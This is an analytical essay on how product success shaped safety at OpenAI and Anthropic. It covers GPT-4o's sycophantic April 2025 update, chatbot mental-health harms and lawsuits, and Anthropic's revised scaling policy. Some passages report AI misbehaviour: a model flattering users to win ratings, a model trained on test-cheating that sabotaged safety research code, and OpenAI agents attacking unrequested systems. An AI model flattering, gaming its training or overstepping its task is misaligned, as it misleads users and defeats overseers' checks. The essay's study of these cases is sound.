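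Employees disagreed about whether to let Replika continue. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Replika was a simple case because OpenAI could stop supplying one customer, but OpenAI itself ran ChatGPT, which people were also becoming attached to.

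In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice so lifelike that some outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. That autumn, OpenAI safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month. The researchers were surprised to find that the voice made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

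The finding does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But it should worry a company that wants people to use its product more, because some of its heaviest users may be struggling.

### Counting return visits

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's researchers cared whether their demonstrations impressed people. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who managed the product, said this was controversial because researchers did not see why usage should matter. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. By then OpenAI had also hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen.

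OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people may also return because the chatbot praises them or because they depend on it, and OpenAI cannot tell these reasons apart by counting visits.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had updated its personality and helpfulness several times. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes these updates. The method resembles the one behind InstructGPT, but several reward signals score each answer on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes how the model behaves.

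For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and gave it newer data. Each change looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

A simplified example shows how small changes can add up. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering answer's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. A change that gives user ratings a weight of 0.2 still leaves the honest answer with the higher score, 0.74 to 0.66.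 A second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.4, and the flattering answer then scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Reinforcement learning then favours flattery each time the model faces this choice.

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

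User approval therefore influenced the model twice, first in training and then in the choice of version. The A/B tests missed the problem because they measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and a model that flatters people can do well on all three.

OpenAI also had people try each model before release, which it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt wrong. The model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

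OpenAI described a vaguer warning, writing that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal tests. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, and it was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Its leaders weighed good metrics against the testers' unease and launched the model because users had liked it. OpenAI later said the decision was "the wrong call".

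The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an older version, which took about 24 hours.

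OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty could block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. ChatGPT's popularity was a direct cause of this change, because usage figures had helped to get the model released and the number of people relying on it made the mistake serious.

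### Harm that the withdrawal did not end

The older version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose recent improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him dangerous information. His parents sued OpenAI in August. The April update, HH, cannot explain how Raine's conversations about suicide began, because they started a month before it came out. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a separate problem from flattery.

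Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of the people went to hospital and three died. In another well-known case, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Toronto, that he had discovered a mathematical formula that would break the internet. Fortune (2025) reported that Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, was paranoid for about three weeks until Google's Gemini chatbot helped him see that the discovery was not real.

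Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who had worked on the Replika question, studied all of Brooks's conversations. He was also worried about long-term safety, and when he left OpenAI in January 2025, he warned that AI labs were racing ahead without reliable alignment methods.

### How many users were in distress

Journalists can find individual cases but cannot tell how common they are. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of weekly users showed signs of three kinds of problem. The table converts these percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time. It also gives the results of OpenAI's tests of an updated version of GPT-5, which had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August.

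| Sign in conversations | Weekly users | People | Acceptable answers, old and new GPT-5 | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% | 42% |

Software graded the answers for the fourth column, and mental health clinicians judged those for the last column. The rows for users cannot be added because one person may show several of these signs.

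Such rare problems are hard to count. In a group of 10,000 users, seven might show real signs of psychosis or mania. A detection system that finds all seven but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others will flag about 17 people, more than half of them by mistake. A system that flags people less readily will miss some who need help. OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

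The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any group of 800 million people includes many with serious mental health problems. But a weekly figure understates how many people have such conversations over a year. OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 came out, so the estimates cannot show how common these signs were in the spring, when GPT-4o was the default.

Altman had said that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

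The improvements in GPT-5 were probably real but smaller than some of the reported figures. OpenAI explained in an addendum to GPT-5's safety report that it had built its tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly, which partly accounts for the old model's low scores. OpenAI estimated that the update cut unsuitable answers in real conversations by 65% to 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians found smaller reductions, of 39% to 52%, even though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They judged a different, deliberately difficult set of conversations, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

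There is also outside evidence of some improvement. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a child safety group, and psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over many messages.

### New safeguards and a new growth target

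On 2 September 2025, shortly after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published a 120-day plan. It included parental controls, easier access to emergency services, connections to trusted contacts and a council of experts on mental health and young people, according to *OpenAI's mental health roadmap* in Becker's Behavioral Health. By November, OpenAI was also searching conversations for mentions of suicide and self-harm. Parents could receive an alert if their child indicated a plan to hurt themselves, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during long sessions. The company promised age verification in December, with a more restricted model for teenagers.

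The work began before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit probably sped up some of these measures, especially the ones for parents. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had told colleagues in June what his team was doing for vulnerable users. GPT-5, which flattered users less and resisted delusional ideas more, came out in August, after OpenAI had learned from the April update.

Some users hated the change because they found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

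The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange." According to four employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The more widely reported code red followed in December.

Both popularity and competition contributed to this target, since OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and feared losing them to rivals. The target does not prove that OpenAI weakened its safeguards, and the company said a later update reduced sycophancy while keeping the chatbot warm. But HH had done better than safer versions on daily return visits, and OpenAI still judged its product by a similar measure.

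### The model behaviour team and Andrea Vallone

In August 2025 OpenAI moved most of the model behaviour team under Max Schwarzer, who led post-training. WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI* reported that the team's leader, Joanne Jang, left to start a group exploring new ways for people to interact with AI.

In the sycophancy episode, this team had warned against HH, but over the years it had also helped make ChatGPT sound like a warm, empathetic friend. Moving the team next to the people who train the model may have let it correct problems earlier. The move may also have made the team less independent, because the manager responsible for producing new versions was now in charge of the people who had objected to one.

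Model policy, a separate safety team under Andrea Vallone, led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. It was largely responsible for the October estimates and the consultations with more than 170 clinicians. Vallone wrote that she had spent the past year on "a question with almost no established precedents". That October, she announced internally that she would leave at the end of the year. Her team then reported directly to Heidecke while OpenAI looked for a replacement.

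Two people familiar with Vallone's departure told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times. Vallone did not comment, so her reasons are unclear. The newspaper listed her among employees who had left over OpenAI's shift from long-term research to ChatGPT, but her case does not fit that description well because her work was about ChatGPT. If the two people are right, she was caught between keeping attached users safe and making a chatbot people wanted to return to.

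In January 2026, Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team, which studies risks from AI models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Anthropic evidently considered experience with distressed chatbot users relevant to alignment research.

### Results by late 2026

OpenAI continued the work after Vallone left. It wrote in an update on the lawsuits that it had developed tests simulating long conversations about mental health. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually. The tests and the changes both addressed the weakness that the Raine case had exposed and that Vasan had found in GPT-5.

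In September the company released a public set of mental health tests developed with more than 80 experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that earlier tests had focused on emergencies and neglected more ordinary conversations, such as those about stress or difficult relationships. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by then. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would have been about 1.5 million people a week.

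The safeguards for teenagers did less well. In October 2026, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, found that it failed in five key areas and called it an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). That same month, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported that OpenAI's alerts for parents did not always reach them in tests.

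A year earlier, Common Sense Media had contributed to a finding that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Both results can be true, since a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be unsafe for a 14-year-old. Understaffing may be part of the problem. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

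Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising its products as safe when they were harmful, especially to children. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Private plaintiffs filed more suits that week, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them. The claims in these suits are allegations.

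The states repeat many of the arguments they used against Meta, which settled in August. ChatGPT's popularity exposed OpenAI to the kind of lawsuit that social media companies face. The states also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research. OpenAI made that promise to researchers working on superhuman AI, but the states use it to argue that the company misled ordinary customers.

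### Character.AI

Character.AI had a similar problem and fewer resources. Two former Google employees, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, launched the company in 2021. Its app lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or characters users invent. The company reached a $1 billion valuation in just over a year, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

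In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families alleged that the company's chatbots gave children sexual content or encouraged self-harm and violence. Character.AI added links to mental health resources after the lawsuits began. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in early 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

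Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. State attorneys general told the court that the company had marketed its app as harmless entertainment despite knowing of serious safety risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They said the app reached more than 20 million people a month.

Poor safety alone does not explain Character.AI's bankruptcy. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* emphasised high development costs. The company also had to compete with ChatGPT and Gemini.

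Character.AI had about 70 employees in 2025. Its main product was conversations with lifelike characters, so safeguards that limited those conversations threatened the whole business. OpenAI could restrict emotional conversations and still sell ChatGPT for work, study and programming. Yet both companies introduced their strongest protections for minors only after parents had sued.

### Displacement or discovery?

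OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, months before the emails and the GPT-4o update made harm to users a priority. These dates contradict the simplest version of the view that work on user harm displaced long-term safety.

The newer work could still have made it harder to rebuild long-term research, because both need experienced safety researchers and the attention of the same managers. They probably compete less for computing power, since writing guidelines with clinicians and grading conversations takes far fewer chips than experiments on training large models. Without figures for how OpenAI divided its safety staff, outsiders can't tell how much long-term research the newer work displaced. The conflict between users' safety and growth is much better documented.

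Sycophancy is weak evidence for another view, that wide use revealed alignment failures researchers would not have found in a lab. It is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI trained its model to earn approval when it wanted the model to help people. But the company did not need hundreds of millions of users to discover it. A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had a test for them in 2022, and OpenAI's own staff noticed the problem in HH before release.

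OpenAI needed many users to measure the rarest harms. Suppose a new model raised the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.105%. By the usual statistical standard, an A/B test would need about 110,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No team of testers is that large, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the test would have needed less than 0.05% of them. However, OpenAI had not been looking for the signs, and some delusions take weeks of conversation to develop, longer than a brief test would last.

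The work also filled a gap, since companies had published very little research on these harms. Some of its methods may help with long-term safety. OpenAI now uses AI models to look for misaligned behaviour across millions of conversations, and reports that they have found some problems users did not seem to notice. Superalignment had also planned to use AI to help people judge answers they could not assess alone. ChatGPT conversations provide many real examples for developing such methods, but most show mistakes by today's models rather than a much more capable model deliberately hiding what it is doing.

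## Anthropic's commercial success and its safety commitments, 2022–2026

Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether a lab founded for safety keeps its priorities once its products succeed. Its founders' first important product decision after leaving OpenAI was not to release a working chatbot.

### Claude stays in the lab

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It generally did not publish its capabilities research, and it tried to be careful about demonstrations of the best models, which would include a public chatbot.

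Claude went on general release on 14 March 2023, six days after that essay appeared. Anthropic wrote that it had begun deploying the model because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had closed much of that gap. Once the public had a capable chatbot, keeping Claude private did less to slow a race, and Anthropic still lost customers by doing so.

Money may also have influenced the release of Claude. A commenter in *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that limited public access to Claude began about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had been Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested $300 million. Another commenter doubted that a company with so much funding needed the revenue.

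Some people outside Anthropic believed it had a policy of staying slightly behind its rivals. One commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reported hearing from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front, so its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, where it would speed up a race. If that was ever the policy, it ended by March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and reported that the model beat its rivals on most standard tests. Claude Code did not exist yet, so its success cannot explain the change.

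### Does revenue pay for safety research?

In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argued that safety researchers need the most advanced models, because the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability and because some safety methods work only on large models. Buying access to another company's model would not be enough, since research on a model's inner workings, or on how training changes it, requires the model itself. The essay does not argue that selling models pays for safety research, although people often credit it with that argument.

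The financial argument is that advanced models cost more each year, and customers are one of the few sources of that much money. Anthropic called commercial success central to its mission in the constitution for Claude it published in January 2026, because that success allows research on frontier models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. In 2023, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had written that if Anthropic's reason for releasing Claude was to fund safety research, it should say so.

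The argument depends on how much of the money goes to safety research and whether the benefits of that research outweigh the harm from the race. Anthropic acknowledged that risk in 2023, writing that it had to avoid a situation in which "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies".

The Future of Life Institute found that the number of papers Anthropic published each year on extreme risks almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Over roughly the same period, the company's annualised revenue (its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from about $100 million to more than $9 billion. Papers are a poor measure of effort, and even a company that cared only about safety would not expand its research as fast as its sales. But almost all the new money evidently went to things other than safety research, including much of it to computing power for the company's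 commercial products.

### From an internal tool to a large business

Claude Code is an AI agent that reads a programmer's files, writes and edits code, and runs commands. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, built the first prototype in September 2024 as an experiment. Gergely Orosz reported a year later that about half of Anthropic's engineers were using it within five days of its internal release. Some colleagues wanted to keep it private because it made them so much more productive. Anthropic released it in February 2025 as a "research preview", the label OpenAI had given ChatGPT, and opened it to everyone that May.

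Anthropic published the following figures in its funding and product announcements:

| Date | Anthropic, annualised revenue | Claude Code, annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about $1 billion | not yet released |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | over $500 million |
| November 2025 | – | $1 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | over $2.5 billion |

Claude Code brought in about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue in August 2025 and just under a fifth in February 2026. These shares understate how much Anthropic depended on programmers, because other companies also pay to use Claude in their coding tools.

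Fuller accounts came with the S-1, which Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, when Anthropic took in $1.2 billion. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

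Claude Code's success surprised Anthropic less than ChatGPT's surprised OpenAI. Anthropic had watched its own engineers adopt the tool for months, and nobody there seems to have expected it to be a brief demonstration. Growth still far exceeded its plans. Amodei told a developers' conference in May 2026 that the company had prepared for revenue to grow tenfold in a year, but that it grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. (Revenue that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.) He said this growth was why Anthropic was short of compute.

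### Too few chips

The shortage had affected customers the year before. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its subscriptions, saying that some people ran Claude Code around the clock and others shared or resold accounts. One user on a $200 plan had consumed tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Anthropic had been cautious about ordering chips. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a lab has to commit to data centres long before it knows its revenue, and that it could go bankrupt if it buys for growth that arrives even a year late. A company that buys cautiously will run short of chips whenever demand exceeds its forecast.

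The S-1 shows how far sales outpaced spending on compute. The table's first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus Tully's second-quarter figures. The half-year total for compute expenses, $8.9 billion, comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute costs | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
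| October–December 2025 | – | – | under $0.70 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |

Investors welcomed the change in the last column, but it could have been bad for researchers. Epoch AI estimated that about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers in 2025. If that share still held in early 2026 and serving costs then grew as fast as revenue, spending on serving would have risen from $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion in one quarter. Research spending would have risen only from $2 billion to $2.3 billion, and its share of the total would have fallen from 60% to 41%. The actual fall was probably smaller, because cheaper ways of running the models and higher prices are both likely, and either would have limited it.

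Anthropic has since committed to much more compute. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion and noted that the company must pay 70% of that, or $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. The added capacity could end the shortage, but the required payments also give Anthropic a reason to keep sales growing for years.

### Safety work on coding agents

A coding agent's mistakes can do more harm than a chatbot's bad text, because the agent can delete files, leak passwords or follow hostile instructions hidden in a document it reads. To limit this risk, Claude Code at first asked permission before most actions. People who receive dozens of requests an hour stop reading them, so in October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites the agent can reach and lets it work freely inside those limits. This safety measure also makes the product more pleasant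 to use, because it cut permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

Anthropic also studied how much independence people gave the agent. It reported in February 2026 that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching for trouble. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Researchers could not have learned this in a lab, because people form these habits over hundreds of sessions with a tool they rely on.

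In a third project, described in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks in which cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged code for a safety research project. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour. Because the tasks came from Claude's programming training, the research was useful to the product as well as relevant to more dangerous systems.

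Claude Code's abilities also attracted criminals. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one person had used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That November, it said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets, succeeding in a few cases, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work.

Anthropic's S-1 included a rare estimate of how much revenue a lab earns from misuse. The company estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, Nolan reported. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in the first half of the year, when its adjusted operating profit was $1.6 billion. Anthropic would have lost some profit by stopping these customers sooner, but it would also have freed scarce chips for others. The estimate shows that Anthropic looks for violations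 but often finds them after the customers have paid.

### What Anthropic discloses about safety resources

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them, but he did not give the fraction. Anthropic does not appear to have published the share of its staff, budget or compute that goes to alignment or interpretability.

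*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei said in November that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months. Most had worked on training models or running them for customers. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were also moving.

Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, up from about 160 in July 2023. If "dozens" means 50, the transfers would amount to about 1% of the staff. They would be a larger share of the researchers and engineers who build models, so the transfers would affect that work more than the percentage suggests. But some of those transferred will work on preventing the theft of Claude or blocking abusive customers, and without a starting figure for the alignment teams, we can't tell how much those teams will grow.

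The compute available to Anthropic's safety researchers is just as hard to judge, because they could have far more than in 2022 even if their share of the total had fallen sharply. One per cent of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in six months is $89 million.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy before February 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind from a leading lab. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement of a later version, describes the original as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have particular safeguards in place. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels.

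In its hardest promise, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The promise was meant to hold regardless of lost sales, and it did not depend on what other labs were doing.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, explained the revision of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He noted that Anthropic had always been able to change the policy. The text had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

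Anthropic never had to pause under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy did affect a release. In May 2025 the company applied the third safety level to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. It added software to block such requests and tightened security around the model. Anthropic kept its commitment at a commercially important moment, when Claude Code had just gone on general release and was growing quickly, but the safeguards were ready in time and the launch went ahead.

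### What changed in version 3.0

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains the promise to pause regardless of what others do. It separates the measures Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take to keep catastrophic risk low from those Anthropic will take even if no one else does. Earlier versions combined the two. The strictest safeguards are now mostly among the industry-wide recommendations, and the safety levels that were the basis of the old policy have moved to an appendix of notes.

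In another appendix, on competitors, Anthropic says it will match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts. It would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under the old rule, a dangerous model without safeguards was enough to require a pause. Now Anthropic's own leaders must also judge that the company is ahead.

The company added new duties in exchange. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safety work and, every three to six months, a Risk Report explaining the dangers of its models and how well its protections address them. In some cases, outside experts must review the report. These duties make it easier to see what Anthropic is doing but do less to restrain it, because a company can meet all of them while training a model it considers risky.

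Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had become too uncertain to show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so it was often unclear whether a commitment applied. Governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped, and politicians were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the higher safeguards, such as protecting a model against theft by the best-resourced states, might be impossible for one company. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone, and he denied that the company had made a U-turn.

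Critics objected for different reasons. Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign, because it suggested that methods for controlling risk were not keeping up. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at a research group, thought the policy had been wrong from the beginning. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argued that Anthropic had focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from current products, such as ordinary errors. She said it was now dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing.

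Painter's objection bears more directly on the revision. A promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as its models were approaching the levels at which it might have had to pause. But a company that pauses alone may only lose customers to labs with weaker safeguards. There is good reason to prefer the new version if those labs would carry on regardless, and to prefer the old one if a prominent lab's pause would push governments to act.

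### Competition or success?

Competition explains the revision better than product success does. Anthropic and its employees cited rivals as a reason, Anthropic had anticipated the problem in the 2023 text, and under the new text the company's conduct depends on who is ahead. If Anthropic had been much less successful, it would have faced the same rivals and probably been less confident that pausing would change anything.

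Commercial success increased the revenue Anthropic would risk by keeping its earlier promise to pause. In September 2023 it had little revenue to lose. By February 2026 it had annualised revenue of $14 billion, and its customers could switch to another company's model within minutes. Revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $16.8 billion, after growing by almost 150% in the quarter before. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models having fallen behind in practical quality while OpenAI's improved. If a few months of weaker models reduced growth that much, a long pause would reduce it far more. Competition would cause the loss, and the size of Anthropic's business would make it larger.

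In the same week that the revision dropped a rule about whether to build stronger models, Anthropic kept a rule about how customers could use them, even though this put considerable business at risk. It refused a demand from the US Department of Defense to lift its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors, and the S-1 lists the resulting legal fight among the risks to investors.

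Outside shareholders have limited power over such decisions. Anthropic's legal form requires it to balance profit against the public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board, and the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Pressure from success is therefore likely to come through the founders' own plans, the need to pay for compute, and employees who own shares.

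### Amodei calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

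The first reason is closely connected to Claude Code, Anthropic's most successful product, though neither reason concerns the company's sales. An agent that can do a software engineer's job can also do much of an AI researcher's. That June, Amodei had noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now did most of the programming at the big AI companies, although four years earlier they could hardly write a coherent line. The ability that made Claude Code valuable to customers was also speeding up the research that he now thought dangerous.

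Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these steps. He wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which suggests he was then reluctant to give up that advantage by acting alone.

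Mowshowitz found the same limit in the S-1 six weeks later. In his reading, Anthropic also made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warned that without it the company would lose to its rivals. Amodei was asking for limits on a process that his company told investors it needed. The two positions are compatible if the limits bind every lab equally, so Anthropic has a strong interest in making sure that they do.

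Anthropic went further after its shares began trading on 19 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off the first stage of training until at least January, though some headlines called this a pause in releases. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the delay was not a response to a particular incident.

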